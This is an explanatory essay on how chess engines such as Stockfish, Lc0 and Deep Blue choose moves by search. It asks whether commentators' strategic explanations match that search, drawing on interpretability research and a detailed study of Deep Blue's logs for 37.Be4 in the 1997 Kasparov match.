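# Human Explanations of Game-Engine Moves and the Search That Produced Them

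## How engines choose moves and how people explain them

A game engine is a computer program that chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go. Most engines search by trying many sequences of moves, scoring the position at the end of each, and combining those scores into a single number for each available move. The strongest engines have long been better than any person, and players study their games closely. But an engine outputs only moves and numbers, so anyone who wants a reason in words must get it from a commentator.

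In a tournament game in 2020, for instance, the chess engine Stockfish moved a knight to the square d7. The published commentary explained that the knight would win back material and leave White with two neighbouring pawns that Black could no longer stop. Stockfish's own output instead consists mostly of numbers and moves. Lucidar's *How to use Stockfish in command line* reproduces a session from the starting position. The first line shows a depth of 1, a score of 2 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), a count of 27 positions and the move g1f3, and the next shows a depth of 2, the same score and 53 positions. Longer searches print more lines like these, with larger numbers.

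### Minimax and alpha-beta

Suppose an engine has two moves, A and B, and the opponent has two replies to each. The engine scores the four resulting positions in pawns, and higher numbers are better for the engine's side.

| Move | One reply | Other reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| B | +0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The opponent will pick the reply that is worst for the engine, so each move is worth the lowest score beneath it. The engine then plays the move with the highest value, which is A. Programmers call this rule minimax, and they call the value a move gets from the positions below it a backed-up value. The engine plays A because of one reply to B, the one that scores +0.3. If that reply had scored +0.45, the engine would have played B, even though A's value would be the same.

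Real trees are much larger. Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, puts the average number of moves available in a chess position at about 35. Looking ahead four ply, where a ply is one move by one player, therefore leads to about 1.5 million final positions. Chess programs can't search from the opening to the end of the game, so they have to stop somewhere and call an evaluation function, which scores a position without looking further ahead.

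For decades people wrote these functions by hand. Marsland describes a material part, which counts the pieces, and a strategic part, which combines features such as mobility, control of squares, pawn formation and king safety. Programmers usually let material dominate. *An Update on Game Tree Research* (Kishimoto and Mueller, 2014) gives the typical form, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, had a very elaborate handwritten function. A person could at least look up how much of such a function's score came from king safety.

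Stockfish no longer gives separate scores for king safety or anything else a player would name. The developers announced in the release notes for Stockfish 16.1 that they had removed the handcrafted evaluation and that a neural network now did all the scoring. For version 19, released in September 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions, all rescored with a network from a rival project, Leela. According to the Stockfish FAQ, a score of 1.0 used to imply an advantage of one pawn but now means a 50% chance of winning, on a scale the developers fitted to games between equally strong copies of the program.

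An engine can miss a threat that lies just beyond the point where its search stops. Engines reduce this risk by playing out captures and similar forcing moves before they evaluate a position, but Marsland shows how a program can still go wrong. In his example, a bishop is about to win Black's queen, and Black can push pawns into the bishop's path, one after another. Each pawn delays the loss by two ply, so an eight-ply search may end before the queen falls, and the program then counts the queen as saved in exchange for four pawns. Marsland calls this the horizon effect. A spectator who didn't know where the search had stopped could easily mistake the lost pawns for a deep sacrifice.

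Engines search to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, and continue until time runs out, which is called iterative deepening. The last round takes most of the time, so the earlier rounds add relatively little, and the program uses the results of each round to decide which moves to try first in the next. Trying good moves first makes alpha-beta pruning, the main method for shrinking the tree, more effective.

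In the small tree from earlier, the engine has found that A is worth +0.4 and turns to B. If it examines the +0.3 reply first, it can stop there. The opponent can already hold B to +0.3, so B cannot beat A whatever the other reply is worth. Kishimoto and Mueller express the same idea as arithmetic: max(20, min(5, X)) equals 20 for every X, so there is no need to work out X. The algorithm keeps two bounds as it searches the tree. Alpha is the score that the engine's side has already secured elsewhere, and beta is the score to which the opponent can already hold it. The engine drops any branch whose score falls outside these bounds, because that branch cannot change the result.

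Pure alpha-beta returns the same value as full minimax, and with good move ordering it visits only a small fraction of the tree. But it leaves later readers an incomplete record. In the example, the record contains only an upper limit on B's score and omits the +0.9 reply.

Modern engines also prune branches that are probably, but not certainly, irrelevant. In one method, the engine lets a side pass its turn. If that side's position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the engine cuts off the branch, because the opponent probably went wrong earlier. Stockfish also searches unpromising moves to a reduced depth and follows checks and other important moves beyond the official depth. The Stockfish FAQ estimates that plain minimax could not get past a depth of 8 or perhaps 10. Version 15.1 reached depth 50 by considering about 1.5 moves per ply on average, discarding more than 90% of the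 legal moves. As a result, according to the FAQ, the program overlooks some short checkmates that plain minimax would have found at a lower depth. Even on the best hardware, where Stockfish can search over 500 million positions a second, a reported depth of 50 does not mean that it has examined everything 50 ply ahead.

Spectators usually see only the principal variation, the line in which both sides play a best move at every turn. In the small tree, it consists of A and the +0.4 reply. Kishimoto and Mueller point out that every position along the line has the same backed-up value as the starting position, so the line shows where the score comes from. But it leaves out the reply that made B worse than A, so it does not show why the engine rejected B.

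An engine often begins a new round of deepening on the assumption that the score will stay close to the last one, say within a pawn either way, because narrow bounds cut off more branches. If the score falls below this range, the search returns only an upper limit, and the engine has to search again with the lower bound removed. Programmers call this failing low. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Fail-Low* page also records a second use of the term, for positions inside the tree whose score is only an upper bound. The failures that show up in play are those at the top of the tree. For example, a move may look best at depth 12 but turn out at depth 13 to lose a piece. The engine may then switch to another move because it has found a fault in the first. Marsland found that these surprises typically come when one side is winning or losing material.

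### Monte Carlo tree search

Another family of engines samples the tree and averages what it finds. DeepMind developed the modern version, AlphaZero, for Go and then extended it to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Leela Chess Zero, or Lc0 for short, is an open-source chess engine on the same plan. Lc0's *Alphazero Primer* describes a neural network that takes in a position and gives out two things. One is a policy, a probability for each legal move before any search has taken place. The other is a value, the result the network predicts, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. (Lc0's own network gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and the engine turns them into one number.)

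The search consists of many passes down the tree, or visits. On each visit the program follows one move after another until it reaches a position it has not evaluated before. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running average of every position along the path. At each step down, it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value of the positions the search has evaluated so far beneath the move. P is the prior, the network's initial probability for the move. N counts the visits to the current position, and n counts those that continued with this move. The constant c sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. The second term is large for moves with a high prior and few visits, and it shrinks as n grows. When time is up, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

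Suppose c is 1.5 and the current position has had 100 visits. Move X has a prior of 0.5, 80 visits and an average of 0.10. Move Y has a prior of 0.1, 19 visits and an average of 0.15. The formula gives X about 0.19 and Y about 0.23, so the next visit goes to Y. If the search ended now, though, the engine would play X despite its lower average, because the network's higher prior for X led the search to visit it most.

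Averages also take longer than minimax to reflect a strong reply by the opponent. If we treat the four scores from the small tree as values on the network's scale, B averages 0.6 and A 0.45 after one visit to each reply, so B looks better. But the selection rule also applies to the opponent's moves, and the 0.3 reply is better for the opponent, so the search visits it more often and B's average falls towards 0.3. Both methods end up preferring A, but minimax does so in one step, while Monte Carlo tree search gets there gradually as visits accumulate.

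Both kinds of engine are in use at the top level. Stockfish searches with alpha-beta and Lc0 with Monte Carlo tree search, and the two have repeatedly met in the final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading contest between programs. In 2026 a newcomer, Reckless, took Lc0's place in the final and lost to Stockfish by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. The old contrast between a calculating engine and an intuitive, neural one has mostly disappeared, since Stockfish also uses a neural network to evaluate positions. The main remaining difference between Stockfish and Lc0 is how they search, though their networks also differ in size. Stockfish's is small and very fast, while Lc0's is a large transformer, the type of network behind today's language models.

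### What annotators do

Stockfish gives evaluations and a best move, and websites add labels such as "blunder" or "brilliant", according to the Stockfish FAQ. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, call engines "silent experts" for this reason. Someone annotating an engine's game sees the moves, and often the score and the principal variation, but not the millions of other lines, most of which the engine has not kept. The annotator infers a move's purpose from what is visible and describes it in terms of plans and themes.

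The habit comes from writing about people. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 3* (2026), a report on a world championship game between Gukesh D and Javokhir Sindarov, praises a king move by Gukesh because it "connects Black's rooks" and also works tactically. The report also remarks that, with an earlier pawn advance, Gukesh had signalled his intention to expand on the kingside. Gukesh may have had that intention, and a reporter can ask him after the game.

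Annotators use the same vocabulary for engines, but they cannot ask an engine why it chose a move. In *Game Changer*, their book on AlphaZero's games, Matthew Sadler and Regan promise insight into "how the AI thinks and plays". They identify themes such as the mobility of its pieces and the simple, schematic way it builds up an attack on the king. Sadler, a grandmaster, later drew positional lessons from games between engines for another book with New in Chess. Players may well learn a lot from these themes. However, AlphaZero's input consisted of the locations of the pieces, a few preceding positions and details such as castling rights, and did not include the concept of a schematic attack. A similar concept may have formed in its network during training, but an annotator cannot tell from the moves whether one did.

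### Plausible, faithful, rationale, confabulation

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems have terms for this difference. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation "plausible" if people find it convincing and "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the system reached its decision. An explanation can be either one without the other. For the small tree, "A keeps a solid position" could be plausible. A faithful explanation is "One reply to B brings it down to +0.3", which few readers would find satisfying.

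Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can measure only an explanation's plausibility, because people who understood the system well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Nor does a useful explanation have to be faithful to how the system reached its answer. They imagine a program that explains its answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, since sensible-looking ones go with correct answers, yet none of the highlights show what the program relied on. Likewise, grandmasters' approval of an annotation is good evidence about the chess but very weak evidence about the engine. Because any explanation loses something by simplifying, Jacovi and Goldberg would rather ask how faithful it is, and for which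 cases, than pass or fail it.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, make a different distinction, between an explanation and a rationale. An explanation, in their usage, can expose a system's internal data, possibly in a form that only specialists can read. A rationale justifies an action in ordinary language, as if a person had taken it, and is not meant to reveal the machine's workings. They built a rationale generator for the arcade game Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. People said aloud why they made each move as they played, and a network learned from their words to produce similar sentences. For a step forward, for example, it wrote that the way ahead was clear and the frog could safely advance. Its input was the state of the board, the frog's position, the latest action and the number of lives left. It got no record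 of how the playing program had weighed its options, so it had roughly the same kind of information as a chess annotator. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they give up an accurate view of the decision for speed and easy reading.

They also note that people do something similar about themselves, giving believable motives that need not match any process they can consciously access. Psychologists call such an account confabulation when the person makes it up after the fact and sincerely but wrongly presents it as the real cause. The word normally applies to people explaining their own behaviour, so using it for an annotator explaining a machine's stretches it somewhat. It fits when the annotator believes the engine moved for the stated reason but the search chose the move because of something else. If the annotator offers the same explanation only as a helpful way to think about the position,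 it is a rationale.

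## What would count as the reason for a searched move

Suppose an annotator writes, "The engine pushed its a-pawn to stop Black's counterplay on the queenside." This can be read as a process claim, which is a claim about what in the engine's computation produced the move. It would then mean that Black's chances on the queenside entered the computation and led the program to choose the pawn move. The sentence can also be read as a merit claim, which is a claim about the chess. It would then mean that the pawn move is good because it stops Black's play, however the engine came to choose it.

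The sentence can be correct about the position without giving the engine's reason for the move. Suppose White's only serious alternative was to push the h-pawn one square. That would leave g3 unguarded and let a black knight land there, attacking the queen and a rook together, so the search gives the h-pawn move a low score. The engine plays the a-pawn move instead because of this fork, and nothing on the queenside has affected either score. The a-pawn move does solve White's main problem, since Black's queenside pawns would otherwise have broken through twenty moves later, but the search stopped well before that point.

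An explanation can also be correct as a process claim but false as a merit claim. In Marsland's example of the horizon effect, the program gives up four pawns because its search shows the queen surviving. "It gave up the pawns to save the queen" accurately describes why the program chose those moves, but the queen falls anyway.

Annotators probably mean the merit claim most of the time, because they want to teach chess and rarely have the engine's record. Sadler (2025), for example, went back over a game from the English Championships to draw lessons about the correct method of defence. But people also use "to stop" to describe an intention, and most readers learned to read commentary on human games, where the two claims usually go together. A person tends to find a good move by noticing what is good about it, but an engine can arrive at the same move without any step that corresponds to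 noticing. Readers who keep their old habit will therefore take the comment as a report of the engine's purpose.

The two claims also need different evidence. Anyone with a strong engine can check a merit claim by playing the position out with and without the a-pawn move. Checking a process claim requires information about the computation, from a log of the search or an experiment on the program.

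### How long a complete reason has to be

In a minimax search, the scores of the end positions settle which move the engine plays. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning*, worked out how many of those scores it takes. They considered a uniform tree, in which every position offers b moves and every line runs to depth d. To establish the minimax value of such a tree, a program must score at least

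b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

end positions. The first pair of brackets means rounding up and the second means rounding down, which matters only when d is odd. No cleverer algorithm can get round the limit. Hsu (2012), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning*, restates the theorem in its general form: whatever method a program uses to find the value, there is some ordering of the moves in which alpha-beta examines no end position that the other method skips.

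With three moves per position and a depth of two, there are nine end positions and the formula gives 3 + 3 − 1 = 5. Call the engine's moves P, Q and R, and suppose P is best and worth +0.4. To establish this, the engine has to score all three replies to P. A single reply that scores +0.3 is enough to rule out Q, and a single reply that scores +0.1 is enough to rule out R. The remaining four positions could have any scores, and the engine would still play P.

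The general formula comes from the same two tasks. A proof that the engine's side can get at least a certain score needs only one move for that side at each of its turns, but it must cover every reply, which takes b^⌊d/2⌋ end positions. A proof that the opponent can hold the engine's side to that score needs only one reply at each of the opponent's turns, but it must cover every move the engine's side could make, which takes b^⌈d/2⌉. In *Best-First Fixed-Depth Minimax Algorithms*, Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1995) describe these as solution trees, the smallest trees that prove a bound. The two trees share one end position, where the principal variation finishes, so the formula subtracts 1 to avoid counting it twice.

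In chess, with 35 moves per position and a depth of twelve ply, each half takes 35^6, or about 1.84 billion, positions, for a total of about 3.7 billion. A person checking one position per second without stopping would need more than 116 years.

An explanation is only slightly shorter if it has to show that the chosen move is the best but not exactly what the move is worth. The proof can then leave out the opponent's best defence against the chosen move, which saves about 50 million positions but still leaves more than 3.6 billion.

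Real chess trees are not uniform, and some of the differences reduce the search. Two orders of the same moves often lead to the same position, so a program that recognises the repeat can reuse its earlier result. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, found that this made the smallest sufficient tree about four times smaller at depth nine in the chess program Phoenix. For 35 moves per position and nine ply, the formula gives 54 million end positions, and a quarter of that is still more than 13 million. The formula does not apply to Stockfish's riskier pruning, which never proves the minimax value. But even at Stockfish's 1.5 moves per ply, a search of 50 ply would reach over 600 million positions.

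A program doesn't look for the shortest proof, either. Plaat and colleagues describe a position in which two replies would each refute a move. One starts a series of checks that wins a queen, and the other leads through quiet moves to a small positional advantage and takes far more searching. If the program tries the quiet reply first and finds it good enough, it never examines the checks. An annotator would almost certainly write that the move loses the queen. That is true, and a better lesson for the reader, but the program rejected the move because of the small positional advantage.

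Some moves have a reason that is both short and complete. Suppose the engine finds a checkmate in three moves, and each check leaves the opponent one legal reply. The whole proof is a single line of five ply. If there were two legal replies each time, the proof would have four lines, still short enough to print in a book. No result is better than checkmate, so the proof can ignore the engine's other possible moves. The annotator's "it forces mate" is then correct as both a merit claim and a process claim, because the line that makes the move good also produced the score that made the engine play it.

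A single refutation can work in a similar way. "Why didn't the engine take the pawn?" is a request for a contrastive explanation, which gives the reason the engine chose its move over a named alternative. If taking the pawn allows a fork, and each of the few replies to the fork loses the queen, those lines are a complete reason for leaving the pawn alone, but they do not explain why the engine preferred its move to the thirty or so others.

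### When the value is an average

Monte Carlo tree search has no equivalent of this proof. It stops after a certain number of visits and produces an estimate to which every visit has contributed. If a move received 8,000 visits and the network had scored one of those positions 0.4 higher, the move's average would have risen by 0.00005, although a different score early in the search could have mattered more by sending later visits elsewhere. There is usually no single position that a person could point to as the reason for the move, as they could point to the reply that ruled out Q in the minimax tree with moves P, Q and R.

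A refutation still counts against a move, but only gradually, as visits accumulate. If the search stops too early, the engine plays the refuted move. So even "it avoided the move because of the knight fork" is an incomplete account of the process, because the outcome also depended on how long the search ran.

The network's prior is a harder case. In the earlier example, the engine played move X because of its higher prior, although Y had the better average. "The network gave X a high prior" is therefore a large part of the true process claim, and someone could confirm it by swapping the two priors and rerunning the search. But it is unsatisfying as a reason for playing X, because it doesn't explain why the network rated X so highly. That explanation lies in the network's internal activity and its training, and researchers have used small models called probes to look for human concepts there.

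### Whether a theme can be a cause

A sceptic can now argue that strategic themes are no part of the reason for a searched move, because the program compared numbers. It never formed the idea of counterplay, let alone decided to prevent it, and it would have played the same move if nobody had ever invented the word. The annotator found a theme that suited the move and presented it as the cause.

The representational theory of belief and desire, which some philosophers hold, supports the sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998), the theory is that a person believes something only if a representation in their mind means it and plays the right part in their thinking. By the same standard, an engine wants to stop counterplay only if some structure inside it means "stop the counterplay" and helps to select the move. An ordinary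 alpha-beta search contains no such structure. But the standard is demanding even for people. Most readers have always believed that lions don't eat with knives and forks, though few can have had that thought before now.

Older engines did explicitly represent some themes, which counts against the sceptic. Handwritten evaluation functions had a term for king safety, for example, though Marsland's list of typical terms does not include counterplay. If a programmer set the weight of the king-safety term to zero and the engine then chose a different move, "it moved for the sake of king safety" would be a well-supported process claim about the original move. But the engine applied the term to positions at the end of its search, several moves away from the one in the annotator's diagram, where the king might not yet be in any visible danger.

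A theme can also be a regularity in what the search finds. Marsland reports that programs record moves that have refuted a line and try them early in other lines, because a move that refutes one line often refutes another. If the same advance of a black pawn defeats hundreds of White's attempts, the program will record that advance and keep returning to it. "Black's pawn advance was the problem White had to solve" would then come fairly close to describing the search, although in plain alpha-beta the record affects only how fast the program finds the value.

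The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives a harder case in *Brainstorms*. The designer of a chess program criticized a rival program by telling him, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Dennett found the remark useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet nothing in the rival program meant "I should get my queen out early." The habit emerged from computations about other things. It was also a weakness, so the designer's remark was not a merit claim.

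*Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) suggests two ways such a program might have come to bring its queen out early. It may have considered its less valuable pieces first and turned to the queen only when none of their moves scored well enough. If its evaluation rewarded aggressive moves, which are hard to find in the opening, it would turn to the queen much too soon. Or it may have used poor tactics for seizing the centre, which good opponents exploited until only the queen could protect its knights. Cummins thinks the designer's remark would then be misleading, because bringing the queen out would be the opponent's goal, and neither the program nor its programmer would think that it should come out.

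He also imagines a program with an explicit instruction to bring the queen out early. He argues that even then, the belief is the programmer's. The program carries out the instruction much as a rubber band stretches when pulled, without representing any rule about stretching. The program cannot use the instruction as a premise or check it against evidence.

The designer's remark is true of what the program does over many games, but it predicts the behaviour of all these programs about equally well, so its success cannot show which one is playing. An experiment could distinguish them. If the reward for aggression were smaller, the program that leaves its queen until last would stop bringing it out so early. The program with poor tactics would keep its queen at home against opponents who left its knights alone. The program with the explicit instruction would bring its queen out in both cases.

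*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) gives a general argument about what makes such remarks true. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every item, even if the description contains some errors. A picture of black bars still contains the bars when a quarter of its dots are wrong, and describing it as "black bars, with a quarter of the dots wrong" is useful.

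Dennett then imagines a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. The computer might need some ten trillion cells. Someone could predict its next chess move by calculating every cell through hundreds of thousands of steps. But anyone who knew how to read its symbols could make a good guess almost at once by asking what a player in that position would want to do. The guess works because it uses a pattern in the machine's behavior. For Dennett, that pattern is enough to make statements about the machine's beliefs and goals true, even if no part of the machine corresponds to a particular belief or goal. The pattern can come from the combined effect of many small details. He compares it to a bird's wing, which conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

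Knuth and Moore's bound counts positions, and a single sentence can be true of billions of them. If nearly all of White's other moves fail because a black pawn gets through on the queenside, the annotator's theme summarizes a very large part of the search in a few words, and the sceptic is wrong to call it an invention.

However, Dennett's argument alone does not justify a typical annotation. He defends patterns because they predict what comes next, and an annotator who names a theme after seeing the move has not yet predicted anything. The predictions are also not very exact. Dennett remarks in a footnote that treating a chess opponent as a rational player usually rules out only ninety percent of the legal moves. With 35 legal moves, that leaves three or four, and the annotator often has to explain why the engine preferred one of those to the others.

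Dennett also accepts that the same data can contain several real patterns. He describes two people who bet on the next item in a series. One uses a simple pattern with many errors, the other uses a complicated pattern with few, and both get rich. Two annotators might likewise explain an engine's style by different themes and both predict its moves better than chance. Their success would be evidence that the themes describe the engine's play. To support a process claim about one move, they would still have to show that the theme accounts for the difference between that move's score and the scores of the alternatives.

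### Sadler's many games

Matthew Sadler has probably spent as much time as anyone putting engine play into words. In a 2022 interview with Derek Metcalf for The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, he called presenting engine analysis to users in a helpful form one of the holy grails of online chess. He was not very impressed by DecodeChess, a service that turns Stockfish's output into ordinary language. In his experience it produced one very good insight along with about fifty irrelevant ones. He said automatic tools worked well for obvious tactical blunders. One would expect this from the arithmetic, because a blunder usually has a short refutation, but strong players seldom need help with such blunders.

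Sadler thought that anyone who wanted explanations from an engine should look in its evaluation, because the search is "way too deep". But he also said that the handwritten evaluation in older versions of Stockfish initially got a lot wrong, and that the search then corrected the errors. He took much the same view of the small neural network that had replaced it by then.

These two opinions are hard to combine when explaining the move the engine finally plays. Where the search has overruled the evaluation, an explanation taken from the evaluation gives the reasons for a different move. Such an explanation is right only when the engine would have chosen the same move with little or no search. Sadler's advice makes more sense for Leela. He estimated that Leela still played like a strong International Master, one rank below grandmaster, when it was limited to the current position. A move chosen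 that way depends entirely on the network, so there is no search to explain. Leela is far stronger with a full search, so some of its best moves must depend partly on the search.

His own method is to set up a position, have engines play many games from it under different conditions, and look for what recurs, without examining the inside of the engine. From these games he might conclude that a player has to exchange queens, or rooks, in this type of position. *A typical Colle-Zukertort position* (Sadler, 2025) starts from a similar observation. While Sadler was analysing one game with engines, they repeatedly listed the same pawn capture among their top three moves.

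The method mainly yields merit claims, and fairly good ones. Engines play the resulting positions better than any person could, and a theme that recurs across many games is unlikely to be an accident of one line. But simply counting results can mislead. If White wins most of the games in which the queens come off, this may be because White exchanges queens when already winning. A fairer comparison would start some games just after the exchange and others from a comparable position with the queens still on. Sadler's habit of trying one thing and then another partly does this.

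The games are much weaker evidence for process claims. The engine had not seen the other games when it chose its move in the original one, so it could not have used their results. The recurring exchange is a good reason to suspect that its search contained similar lines, in which positions without queens scored better. But the engine may have chosen the move for a tactical detail that never came up again. In that case, an explanation based on the games would be wrong about why the engine chose the move, though it would still be right about the position.

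Sadler told Metcalf that Peter Heine Nielsen, who helped Magnus Carlsen prepare for his games, had explained how the team reached one of its ideas by thinking of AlphaZero. They reasoned that because AlphaZero liked one thing, it might like this too. Sadler had studied AlphaZero's games for a book and had never seen it use the idea, but he was impressed and regarded the connection as human creativity.

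## Commentary compared with Deep Blue's logs

Sadler had no record of the searches behind the moves he described, but Deep Blue logged its searches. It beat Garry Kasparov, then world champion, by 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997, and newspapers and grandmasters began explaining its moves almost at once. According to Mader's *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5* (2006), IBM put the logs on its website about three years later. The early commentators therefore wrote without seeing the logs, but anyone can now compare their explanations with them.

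In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe the machine they built, which had 480 purpose-made chess chips and 30 ordinary processors. One processor searched the top of the tree and handed positions to the other 29, which searched a little further and left the last few ply to the chips. In searches longer than a minute, the machine averaged 126 million positions a second. A three-minute search covered every line to about 12 ply and followed some forcing sequences to nearly 40 ply.

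Each chip also contained the evaluation function, which added up values for about 8,000 patterns. These ranged from a certain piece on a certain square to concepts that a player would recognise, including king safety, trapped pieces and blockade.

### The bishop move in game 2

The most famous move of the match was 37.Be4 in the second game, meaning that White moved a bishop to the square e4 on move 37. Three dots mark a move by Black, and a square with no letter before it marks a pawn move, so ...e4 means that Black moves a pawn to e4.

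Deep Blue played White, and Kasparov's position was cramped. Many observers expected 37.Qb6, a queen move that seemed to win pawns. Deep Blue put its bishop on e4 instead, directly in front of Black's pawn on e5.

The grandmaster John Nunn annotated the game that year, and Albert Silver (2015) reprints his notes in *Deep Blue's cheating move*. Nunn explained that Black's only chance of counterplay was to push the e-pawn and activate his bishop, and that 37.Be4 prevented this. Hartston (1997), in *Chess*, his column for The Independent, called White's whole play "a masterpiece of subtlety" that denied Black any counterplay. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich, in *A new era*, write that the machine's apparent patience and planning seemed eerily human to Kasparov's camp.

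After the third game, Kasparov suggested that people might have been choosing the machine's moves, according to *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997). The paper also quotes him as writing after the match that the machine had turned down a "decisive short-term advantage" and shown "a very human sense of danger". Unlike Nunn's note, which is mainly about the merit of the play, Kasparov's comments are about how the moves were chosen, and the log is direct evidence on that question.

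Robert Hyatt, in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, reproduces the log for this move. The scores are in centipawns.

| Round of deepening | Moves and scores printed | Seconds elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Qb6 53 | 9 |
| 10 | Qb6 55 | 33 |
| 11 | Qb6 32, then Be4 37 | 182 |
| 12 (unfinished) | Be4 37 | 199 |

Deep Blue ranked Qb6 first until the eleventh round of its search, when the move's score dropped and Be4 overtook it. At its average speed, the machine would have examined roughly 23 billion positions by then, more than four fifths of them in that one round. It started a twelfth round, ran out of time after 199 seconds and played Be4.

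These numbers don't fit Kasparov's description. The machine never scored Qb6 above 0.55 of a pawn in the printed rounds, so its scores showed no decisive advantage to turn down. The two moves' scores were 0.05 apart when it switched. The real gap may have been larger, since the score of a move that fails low can be an upper limit, but nothing in the log suggests that the machine gave up material for safety. Hyatt thinks Kasparov miscalculated when he assumed that Qb6 won a pawn.

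Schaeffer and Plaat gave a more accurate account in 1997. They wrote that Qb6 had failed low because Kasparov would have had compensation for the material he lost. They also wrote that the machine had spent about 15 minutes on the move, but the log shows less than three and a half. Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich report 15 minutes for move 35, so the figure may belong to that move instead.

The log does not show why Qb6 dropped, because it prints a line of play only for the move in first place. The lines from rounds nine and ten contain a clue. In both, the queen goes to b6, the players exchange a pair of rooks, Black's bishop retreats to c7, the queen gives check on e6, and White then plays Be4. Be4 was therefore part of the machine's predicted line even when Qb6 ranked first. Black never plays ...e4 in either line, but White's bishop gets to that square first, so the absence of ...e4 is weak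 evidence against Nunn's explanation.

Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty, ran it on the same position. Crafty also began with Qb6, scoring it at about 1.1 pawns, and its predicted line had the same rook exchange, bishop retreat and queen check. Six seconds into the search, at depth 23, the score started to fall, and it settled at about half a pawn. Crafty had found that Black could play his other rook to a8 instead of retreating the bishop. In the new line, the players exchange the remaining rooks and then the queens, leaving each side with a bishop and pawns. Black doesn't play ...e4 in this line either, and White's king eventually moves to e4. About twenty seconds later, Crafty switched to Be4, with a score of 0.70.

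If Deep Blue dropped Qb6 for the same reason as Crafty, a faithful short explanation would be that the queen move let Black exchange too many pieces, and counterplay with the e-pawn would have had little to do with the decision. A shared reason is fairly likely, because both programs started from the same move and predicted the same first replies. But Crafty evaluated positions and chose which lines to extend differently, so it might have marked the move down for a weakness that Deep Blue did not find or gave little weight.

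Nunn's theme may also have affected the choice through the evaluation function. Campbell and colleagues list blockade and restraint among the concepts that the chips scored. A bishop that stops an enemy pawn may have earned a bonus, and because the moves' scores were only 0.05 apart, even a small bonus could have decided the choice. The log gives only total scores, not how much each of the 8,000 patterns contributed. In 1997, someone could have tested this by setting the relevant adjustable values to zero and searching again, but IBM soon dismantled the machine. Even a rerun on the intact Deep Blue might have given a different result, because small differences in timing between its processors affected the search.

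Nunn's note has held up well as a claim about the merit of 37.Be4. The pawn push ...e4 was a real resource for Black, and the bishop move prevented it. In the forum thread *Deep Blue*, Corbit and other posters analysed the position with later engines. Stockfish 14.1 scored 37.Be4 at 2.28 and 37.Qb6 at only 0.64. Its main lines for two other White moves include ...e4, and it evaluated both moves as level.

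The exchanges in Crafty's line may be less good for Black than Crafty thought. Corbit had another engine, Rybka, analyse an ending that arises from the same sequence if White takes the queen on b8. Rybka gave White less than half a pawn in the first second, but more than three pawns after thirteen hours. If Deep Blue rejected Qb6 because of that ending, it did so for a poor reason and still found the better move. (Black could also have kept the queens on, as Stockfish preferred.)

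A poster in the same thread tested Kasparov's suspicion by running Rebel 8, a commercial program released in 1996. It found 37.Be4 within an hour on emulated hardware, so a program could find the move without a grandmaster's help. Fritz 5.32, an old version of the program that commentators used during the match, did not find it. Kasparov may have based his idea of how computers play on engines that grabbed pawns more readily than most. In *Deep Thinking*, which the thread quotes, he apologised to the Deep Blue team and wrote that the engine on his laptop slightly favoured the move in under ten seconds.

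### The pawn capture one move earlier

On move 36, Deep Blue had captured a pawn on b5 with its a-pawn, and Kasparov had recaptured. Grandmasters in the audience had expected the queen to go to b6 here too. Hartston and Nunn both gave the expected line, 36.Qb6 Rd8 37.axb5 Rab8 38.Qxa6 e4. White wins two pawns, but Black advances his e-pawn and can bring his queen to e5 with an attack. Hartston wrote that 36.axb5 followed by 37.Be4 "cut out any such nonsense". Nunn was more careful about the process, asking whether Deep Blue had rejected the line through very deep analysis or whether some subtle programming was involved.

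Silver checked the position with Komodo 8, a leading engine of 2014. Komodo also chose 36.axb5, but it did not rate 36.Qb6 as bad. After 36.Qb6 Rd8, White can play 37.Be4 immediately and keep a strong advantage. Even in Nunn's line, White can decline the pawn on a6 and move the queen to c6, which Komodo scored at 1.82. Nunn gave a good reason not to take that pawn, but not a good reason to avoid 36.Qb6, so he did not explain why 36.axb5 was better. Another annotation of the game, in The Independent, said that the queen move gave White a big advantage on either turn.

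By Mader's reading of the log, Deep Blue spent almost seven minutes on move 36, enough to examine roughly 55 billion positions. Mader wanted to know whether later programs would also choose Deep Blue's capture, so he let two of them search a comparable number of positions. Fritz 9 examined about 75 billion in 21 hours, and Deep Shredder 9 about 66 billion in 47 hours. Both still preferred 36.Qb6. Mader found this odd because he assumed that both had better evaluation functions than Deep Blue had in 1997.

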